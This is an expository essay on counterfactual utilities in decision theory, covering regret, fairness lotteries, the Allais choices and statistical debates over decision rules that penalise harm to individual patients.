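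It is also unclear how far the wider psychological evidence applies. De Brigard (2025), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, notes that much of it comes from young, Western-educated adults, and some from asking people about characters in short stories. Readers of such stories tend to imagine changing what the character did, while people thinking about their own decisions tend to imagine changing circumstances they couldn't control. The story studies may therefore exaggerate how much people blame their own choices, which is what matters for regret theory.

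### The feeling and the fact

A person who never learns what the other option would have brought may feel no regret. Bell discussed such cases in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* and suggested that people may pay a premium to avoid regret. Byrne reports that some older children avoid finding out what they would have got from the options they declined. Good's proof that free information is never worth avoiding doesn't show that they are wrong to do so, because it assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows, and for these children it also changes how they feel.

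If an agent only wants to avoid the feeling of regret, her utilities don't really depend on what would have happened. The feeling is an event in the actual history, so a theory that assigns utilities to whole histories can already include it. The economist Peter Diamond gave an example in 1967 that is harder to treat this way. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal claim to it. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of just choosing one of them, because then, even if Bob gets the kidney and Ann dies, she will have had a chance of getting it.

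Suppose the value of each result depends only on who gets the kidney. The coin toss is then worth

$$0.5\,u(\text{Ann gets it})+0.5\,u(\text{Bob gets it}),$$

which can't be greater than both $u(\text{Ann gets it})$ and $u(\text{Bob gets it})$. Yet people who favor the coin toss think it better than giving the kidney to Ann and also better than giving it to Bob. Their reason needn't involve anyone's feelings, since they could hold the same view if neither patient ever learned how the hospital decided.

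### Values for what would have been

Bradley and Stefánsson's solution is to assign utilities to *combinations* of actual and counterfactual facts. In the simplest case, a possibility is a pair $(h,h')$, where $h$ is the actual history and $h'$ is the history that would have come about if some supposition $S$ had been true. With more suppositions, the list of histories is longer. The agent has a credence $p$ in each pair and a utility $u$ for it, and the desirability of a proposition $X$ is the average utility of the pairs in which it is true:

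$$\mathrm{Des}(X)=\frac{\sum_{(h,h')\in X}p(h,h')\,u(h,h')}{P(X)}.$$

This is Jeffrey's evidential rule applied to a larger set of possibilities. Jeffrey thought the problem of counterfactuals was probably unsolvable, and he accepted Savage's view that people who make Allais's choices have made a mistake. The change to the utilities doesn't require Jeffrey's evidential weights. A causalist could value the same combinations and weight them by her own rule.

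In Diamond's case, suppose Bob gets the kidney if the coin lands heads and Ann gets it if it lands tails. Let an outcome be worth 12 if the other patient would have got the kidney had the coin landed the other way, and 10 if the same patient would have got it either way. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12, and giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 10.

This works for a fair coin, but it doesn't explain why the coin should be fair. If the coin had a 99 per cent chance of landing heads, it would still be true that Ann would have got the kidney on tails, and by the same calculation the toss would still be worth 12. Someone who thinks Ann deserved an *equal* chance needs utilities that also depend on the chances.

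For Allais's choices, Bradley and Stefánsson use a version with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| Lottery 4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1, but Lottery 3 to Lottery 4. The two choices differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair pay the same. If the same ticket settles both lotteries in a pair, the regret formula can't explain the switch, because regret is calculated column by column and is zero in the last column.

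Bradley and Stefánsson describe the regret differently. Someone who wins nothing in Lottery 1 gave up a *guarantee* of winning something, whereas someone who wins nothing in Lottery 3 would probably have won nothing in Lottery 4 either. (Of the 67 tickets that lose in Lottery 3, 66 also lose in Lottery 4.) Let $g$ be the extra disutility of winning nothing after giving up a guarantee, and measure the other utilities in pounds. The four lotteries are then worth

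$$2{,}409-\frac{g}{100},\qquad 2{,}400,\qquad 825,\qquad 816.$$

Both popular preferences follow if $g$ is greater than 900.

### Two assumptions in expected utility

Defenders of expected utility theory usually respond to such preferences by pointing out that only one outcome will actually occur. Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that if a coin lands heads, what would have happened on tails is no reason to change how we rank the outcomes on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson think this argument conflates two assumptions, *ethical actualism* (the view that only what actually happens matters) and *separability* (the requirement that the value of what would happen in one state doesn't depend on what would happen in another).

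Someone can accept separability and reject ethical actualism. Suppose a hospital manager assigns one fixed value to Bob getting the kidney if the coin lands heads and another to Bob getting it if the coin lands tails, and adds the two however the coin lands. The two values don't affect each other, but the manager still cares about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, an agent's desirabilities have the expected utility form if and only if they satisfy both assumptions. So Samuelson's argument would need a defense of separability as well as actualism.

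They also argue that separability, applied to every set of incompatible suppositions, has an unacceptable consequence for belief. It implies that what would happen on one supposition is probabilistically independent of what would happen on another. Suppose you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, and you are about to open one when someone tells you that you would win if you opened the other. You should conclude that the box you chose is empty, so your beliefs about the two boxes can't be independent. This is a strong objection to requiring separability everywhere. A defender of expected utility can limit the requirement to suppositions about states, such as the coin's landing heads, but then has to explain why separability holds there.

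### Does the theory still rule anything out?

Expected utility theory can accommodate Diamond's preference more simply. The philosopher John Broome proposed including regret and unfairness in the descriptions of outcomes, so that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair lottery" and "Ann gets the kidney without one" are different outcomes. But this method can make any choices fit the theory. If a diner picks soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup, we can treat "soup when the alternative is salad" and "soup when the alternative is pasta" as different outcomes. Broome saw this danger and thought that such redescriptions need independent principles.

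Bradley and Stefánsson reply that they explain what makes a lottery fair by relating who gets the kidney to who would have got it, rather than simply adding a new outcome called "fair". They use the same kind of relation to explain regret. Lara Buchak's theory, which explains Allais's choices by adding a separate attitude to risk, can't explain Diamond's, because in her theory a lottery is never worth more than its best prize. Bradley and Stefánsson count it as an advantage that they explain both sets of choices in the same way, but the advantage is modest, since regret about money and concern for fairness between patients may have little in common.

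They also require preferences over all these combinations to meet Jeffrey's conditions. One condition is that if $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, the value of "$X$ or $Y$" must lie between the values of $X$ and $Y$. So even someone who favors the coin toss can't value it above both of the combinations it might produce. Stefánsson (2016) adds in *Desirability of conditionals* that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to that of factual propositions.

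These conditions rule out some preferences but hardly restrict choices. The diner's three choices are compatible with them if her utilities depend on what she turned down. Koch and colleagues likewise find that the standard axioms hold when people rank complete lists of what each option would bring, though choices between the options themselves can still be circular.

The objection therefore succeeds against a theorist who chooses the counterfactual utilities after seeing each choice, but it has less force if the theorist must keep them the same across choices. Suppose someone prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because of a fixed $g$ of 2,000. She should then prefer a 99 per cent chance of £2,500 to a certain £2,400, because the gamble is worth 2,475 − 20 = 2,455. If she refuses the gamble, either $g$ is at least 7,500 or the explanation is wrong, and a few more choices with different prizes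 could help to decide which.

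## Decision rules that penalise harm to individuals

A doctor who wants above all to do no harm compares outcomes much as someone who fears regret does. If a patient dies after treatment, the doctor cares whether the patient would have lived without it. Statisticians have recently built this concern into formal decision rules and debated whether the rules make sense.

### Four types of patient

Suppose a doctor can give a new drug or continue with standard care, and all that matters is whether the patient survives. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one for each decision, and so belongs to one of four types:

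| Type | With standard care | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Always survives | Lives | Lives |
| Never survives | Dies | Dies |
| Saved by the drug | Dies | Lives |
| Killed by the drug | Lives | Dies |

An ordinary utility depends only on the decision and the outcome it actually produces. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the drug's advantage is the share of patients it saves, $s$, minus the share it kills, $k$. A *counterfactual utility* can depend on both potential outcomes, so it can count killing a patient as worse than failing to save one. If a killing has weight $w$, the doctor should give the drug when

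$$s-wk>0.$$

A drug that saves 30 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent raises survival by 10 percentage points. If a death caused by the drug counts as much as a life saved ($w=1$), a doctor should give it. If it counts twice as much ($w=2$), the balance is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, and she shouldn't.

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, cite an example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a drug raises survival equally for men and women but is safe only for women. For instance, it might save 30 per cent of women and kill none, but save 50 per cent of men and kill 20 per cent. An ordinary utility function gives the drug the same value for both groups.

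Any such rule needs a standard of comparison. The earlier paper *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a definition of harm for decisions made by machines, which compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the treatment. If the default is no treatment, the treatment harmed the patient. If the default is whatever the guidelines require, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero. Richens and his coauthors prefer the first answer when the question is about the treatment itself, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do. Someone therefore has to choose a default before applying the definition, and the default in the table above is standard care.

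*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) contrasts this kind of definition with *interventionist harm*, which a treatment causes if it lowers patients' average utility. A drug that saves 30 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent is harmful in the counterfactual sense, because some do worse with it, but not in the interventionist sense.

### What a trial leaves open

The doctor never sees how the same patient fares both with and without the drug. If a patient dies after taking it, either the drug killed her or she would have died anyway. A randomised trial shows how many patients survive under each option, but not how many would survive under one and die under the other.

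Suppose half survive with the drug and half survive without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing, and half the patients always survive while the other half never do. Or perhaps it saves half of them and kills the other half. Both populations would produce the same results in a trial of any size, so the share killed could be anything from none to half. In general, if a proportion $a$ survive with the drug and $b$ without it,

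$$\max(0,\,b-a)\;\le\;k\;\le\;\min(b,\,1-a).$$

The doctor can calculate an ordinary utility without knowing $k$, because $s-k$ always equals $a-b$. But suppose that $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.4 and a killing has weight 2. Then $s=k+0.2$, and the balance $s-2k$ is $0.2-k$. Since $k$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the balance can range from 0.2 to −0.2, and the doctor can't tell from the trial whether to use the drug. If she goes by the worst case, she will withhold a drug that raises survival by 20 percentage points. She could assume that the drug never kills anyone, but then the penalty would have no effect.

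### Losses that data can support

Koch and Imai work out which counterfactual utilities escape this problem. They use *losses*, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and make these assumptions:

- A patient's recorded outcome is her potential outcome under the treatment she received.
- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets which treatment is independent of their potential outcomes, as in a randomised trial.
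- Every such patient has some chance of getting each treatment.

Under these assumptions, they prove that data can determine the difference in expected loss between any two policies, whatever the population is like, if and only if the loss is *additive* in the potential outcomes:

$$\ell(d;\,y_0,y_1,\dots)=h(y_0,y_1,\dots)+\sum_j f_j(d,\,y_j).$$

Here $d$ is the decision and $y_j$ is the outcome under option $j$. Each $f_j$ involves only one potential outcome, so the results for option $j$ are enough to calculate its average. The term $h$ can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare policies. (To learn the expected loss itself, and not just differences, we need a loss that can do without $h$.)

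An additive loss must lead to the same recommendation for the two populations that a trial couldn't tell apart. If a killing has weight 2 and a life saved has weight 1, the drug is worth 0 when half the patients always survive and half never do, but 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 when it saves half and kills half, so the loss is not additive. The same calculation excludes every weight for a killing except 1. When there are only two options, data alone therefore can't support a rule that treats killing as worse than failing to save.

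Some counterfactual terms are additive, but with two options they don't add anything. Let $Y(D)$ be 1 if the patient survives under the chosen option and $Y(1-D)$ be 1 if she would have survived under the other. A doctor might add a penalty $r$ whenever the patient would have survived under the option she rejected, which makes the loss

$$1-Y(D)+r\,Y(1-D).$$

The sum of both potential outcomes is the same whatever she decides, so subtracting $r$ times that sum from the loss doesn't affect the comparison. This leaves $1-(1+r)\,Y(D)$, an ordinary loss that gives survival more weight. Koch and Imai prove that with two options, every additive loss ranks policies exactly as some ordinary loss does.

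With three options this is no longer true. In their example, a judge can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. A crime costs 1, supervision 0.03 and detention 0.30. Of the arrestees, 40 per cent would commit no crime if simply released and 45 per cent would commit none under supervision, while detention prevents all crime. The judge also wants to avoid being needlessly harsh. If he detains someone, he adds a penalty $r$ for each milder option under which that person would have committed no crime. If he supervises someone who would have committed no crime when simply released, he adds $r/10$. The expected losses are:

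| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 |
| Supervise | 0.58 + 0.04$r$ |
| Detain | 0.30 + 0.85$r$ |

Detention is best if $r$ is below about 0.35, supervision if it is between that and 0.5, and release if it is higher. The judge can calculate all this from the crime rates under each option. But no ordinary loss would give the same rankings in every population, because the comparison between detention and release now depends on how well supervision works. If $r$ is 0.3, detention has a loss of 0.555 and beats release. If 70 per cent would commit no crime under supervision, the loss from detention rises to 0.63 and release beats it, although nothing about either has changed. (Supervision would then be better than both.)

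The judge might also want to penalise crimes that his decision causes, as when someone he supervises commits a crime they would not have committed if simply released. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes together, so he can't learn its expected size from the data. With three options, he can therefore penalise needless harshness, but he still can't penalise causing a crime or a death.

### Russian roulette

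Even if the doctor knew the share of each type, she might not like what a harm penalty recommends. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player whose current gun kills him with probability 1/6. He can switch to one that kills him with probability 1/7, and obviously he should. They assume that the two guns are independent and count a life saved by switching as 0.5 and a life lost by switching as −1:

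| With the current gun | With the new gun | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | 0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

Switching is worth

$$0.5\times\frac{6}{42}-\frac{5}{42}=-\frac{1}{21},$$

so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. The result depends partly on the assumption of independence. The two death rates alone allow the share killed by switching to be anywhere from 0 to 1/7, and switching has a positive value if that share is below 1/42. But independence is the natural assumption for two guns.

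Gelman and Mikhaeil compare this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have another, unrelated condition. The probabilities of death are the same as in roulette, but in roulette nothing about the player determines whether a gun would kill him. Here, 5/42 of the population are particular people whom the current antidote would save and the new one would not, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate to switch.

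They therefore suggest treating the outcome with each gun as a chance of survival and averaging over that chance before applying the penalty. Switching is then worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player should switch. Lewis similarly replaced counterfactuals about how a coin would land with counterfactuals about its chances. The line between the two kinds of case isn't always clear. Suppose a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is already fixed, but there is no relevant difference between customers with different numbers, so the company may as well treat the outcomes as chances. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the right treatment depends on why one wanted the penalty.

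Koch and colleagues reply that the remedy has no unique form. If $y_0$ is the outcome with the current gun and $y_1$ the outcome with the new one, with 1 for life and 0 for death, the value of switching is $0.5\,(1-y_0)\,y_1-y_0\,(1-y_1)$, which agrees with the table in all four rows. Putting the survival chances 5/6 and 6/7 into this formula gives −1/21 again. They also prove that with two options, under mild conditions, a rule repaired this way recommends only what some ordinary utility would. In roulette, the repaired rule picks the gun with the better chance of survival. Gelman and Mikhaeil can answer that the penalty still matters when patients' chances differ, as they do in the snakebite example. That is correct, but the doctor then needs to know how each patient's chances under one treatment relate to her chances under the other, and a trial doesn't reveal this.

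Koch and colleagues also defend the original calculation by applying it to a judge's choice between releasing an arrestee and setting cash bail, which may keep him in jail. With the same numbers, 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 if given bail. Assuming independence again, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 per cent of arrestees and causes one for about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks the state should be especially careful not to do harm through coercion may reasonably choose release, although it leads to slightly more rearrests.

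This shows that the recommendation isn't always silly, but the judge can reach it without a counterfactual utility. Bail also burdens people who would never have been rearrested. If the judge considers that burden worse than 1/42 of a rearrest per person, an ordinary utility favors release too. Koch and colleagues point out that the roulette player should also keep his gun under an ordinary utility with a large enough penalty for switching. Their better point is that an absurd recommendation may only show that someone has used the wrong utility for the problem.

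### A cycle of treatments

Sawant and Stensrud's objection is that harm penalties can lead a doctor round in a circle. They invent three treatments for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
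| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment if it would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics pass this test against no treatment, because the half they cure do better than they could have done untreated. Weak antibiotics pass against strong ones, because the half who would have got the worst form of resistant tuberculosis with strong ones do better with weak ones, whichever result they get. The hospital would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

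The cycle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts for no more than escaping nausea. If the hospital instead ranks treatments by average utility, with a fixed utility for each outcome, its preferences can't cycle. With the ranks as utilities, all three treatments score 3.5. Other utilities that keep the same order of outcomes can put any of the three first, but each gives a single ranking. A heavier penalty for harm isn't an attractive solution, because if a harmed patient counts more than five times as much as one who benefits, the hospital never switches and patients get whichever treatment it was already using.

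Transitivity is one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. The others require that the agent can compare any two prospects, that mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers, and that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference. Koch and colleagues prove that a harm penalty is compatible with all four if her preferences range over *potential* outcomes. A prospect then assigns a probability to every combination of a decision and the outcomes of all the options. Her preferences over these prospects meet the four axioms exactly when some counterfactual utility represents them.

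On this view, the hospital's choices don't form a cycle, because a treatment, like the diner's soup, counts as a different prospect when the alternative is different. The three comparisons involve six prospects in three separate pairs, so no prospect is ranked above one and below another. If preferences range only over realised outcomes, there are three prospects, and the hospital's choices among them are circular. Gelman and Mikhaeil were thinking of realised outcomes when they wrote that such utilities violate the axioms, so the theorem doesn't contradict them.

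A further axiom separates ordinary utilities from the rest. It requires the agent to be indifferent to what would have happened under the rejected options. An agent with an additive utility only needs to be indifferent to how the potential outcomes are correlated, and a trial can't reveal that correlation.

The theorem answers the charge of inconsistency but helps the hospital less, because the hospital has still gone from giving no treatment to giving one that leaves most patients worse off. Koch and colleagues say that a doctor with three treatments available should use one utility over all three potential outcomes, which always gives a transitive ranking. Her ranking of two treatments may then depend on the third, as the judge's ranking of detention and release depended on supervision. A hospital that tests new drugs as they arrive also can't include the outcomes of drugs not yet invented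 in its utility. Koch and colleagues show that if it compares treatments in pairs and treats both members of a pair alike, it can be sure of avoiding cycles only with an ordinary utility, apart from a term that is the same whichever treatment it chooses. A harm penalty in such comparisons therefore carries some risk of cycles.

### Whether doctors need the types at all

Mueller and Pearl claim that good policies require counterfactual analysis, and give an example in which it seems to be the only way to detect a harmful treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, object that the comparison is unfair because Mueller and Pearl use data from outside the experiment only in their counterfactual analysis. An analyst who uses the same data to predict the results of interventions also finds the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under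 Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful. This removes one argument for sorting patients into types. But a doctor who already knows that a drug kills some patients, and wants those deaths to count double, still has a reason to sort them, because she needs to know how many patients the drug kills.

Other critics think she shouldn't want this. Koch and colleagues quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and say nobody should use it in practice. Koch and colleagues also quote Sarvet and Stensrud, who complain that we have no direct evidence that the types exist, so policies based on them rest on "an unverifiable metaphysics".

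The types presuppose a definite fact about how each patient would have done on the other treatment, and the example of the untossed coin gives some reason to doubt this. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. It accepts Dawid's point that we shouldn't assume universal determinism, and generalises Pearl's account so that what would have happened can be a matter of chance. A patient could then have a probability of being each type. But this alone doesn't settle the roulette case, because the outcomes with the two guns are still independent, and there is still a 5/42 probability that the player would die if he switched but survive if he didn't.

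Additive losses avoid the complaint about evidence because they use only the results of each option separately. Koch and Imai note that such losses fit the framework without counterfactuals that Dawid proposed in 2000. A doctor choosing between two treatments can therefore use an additive loss without taking a view on patient types, but she will make the same choice as she would with an ordinary loss.
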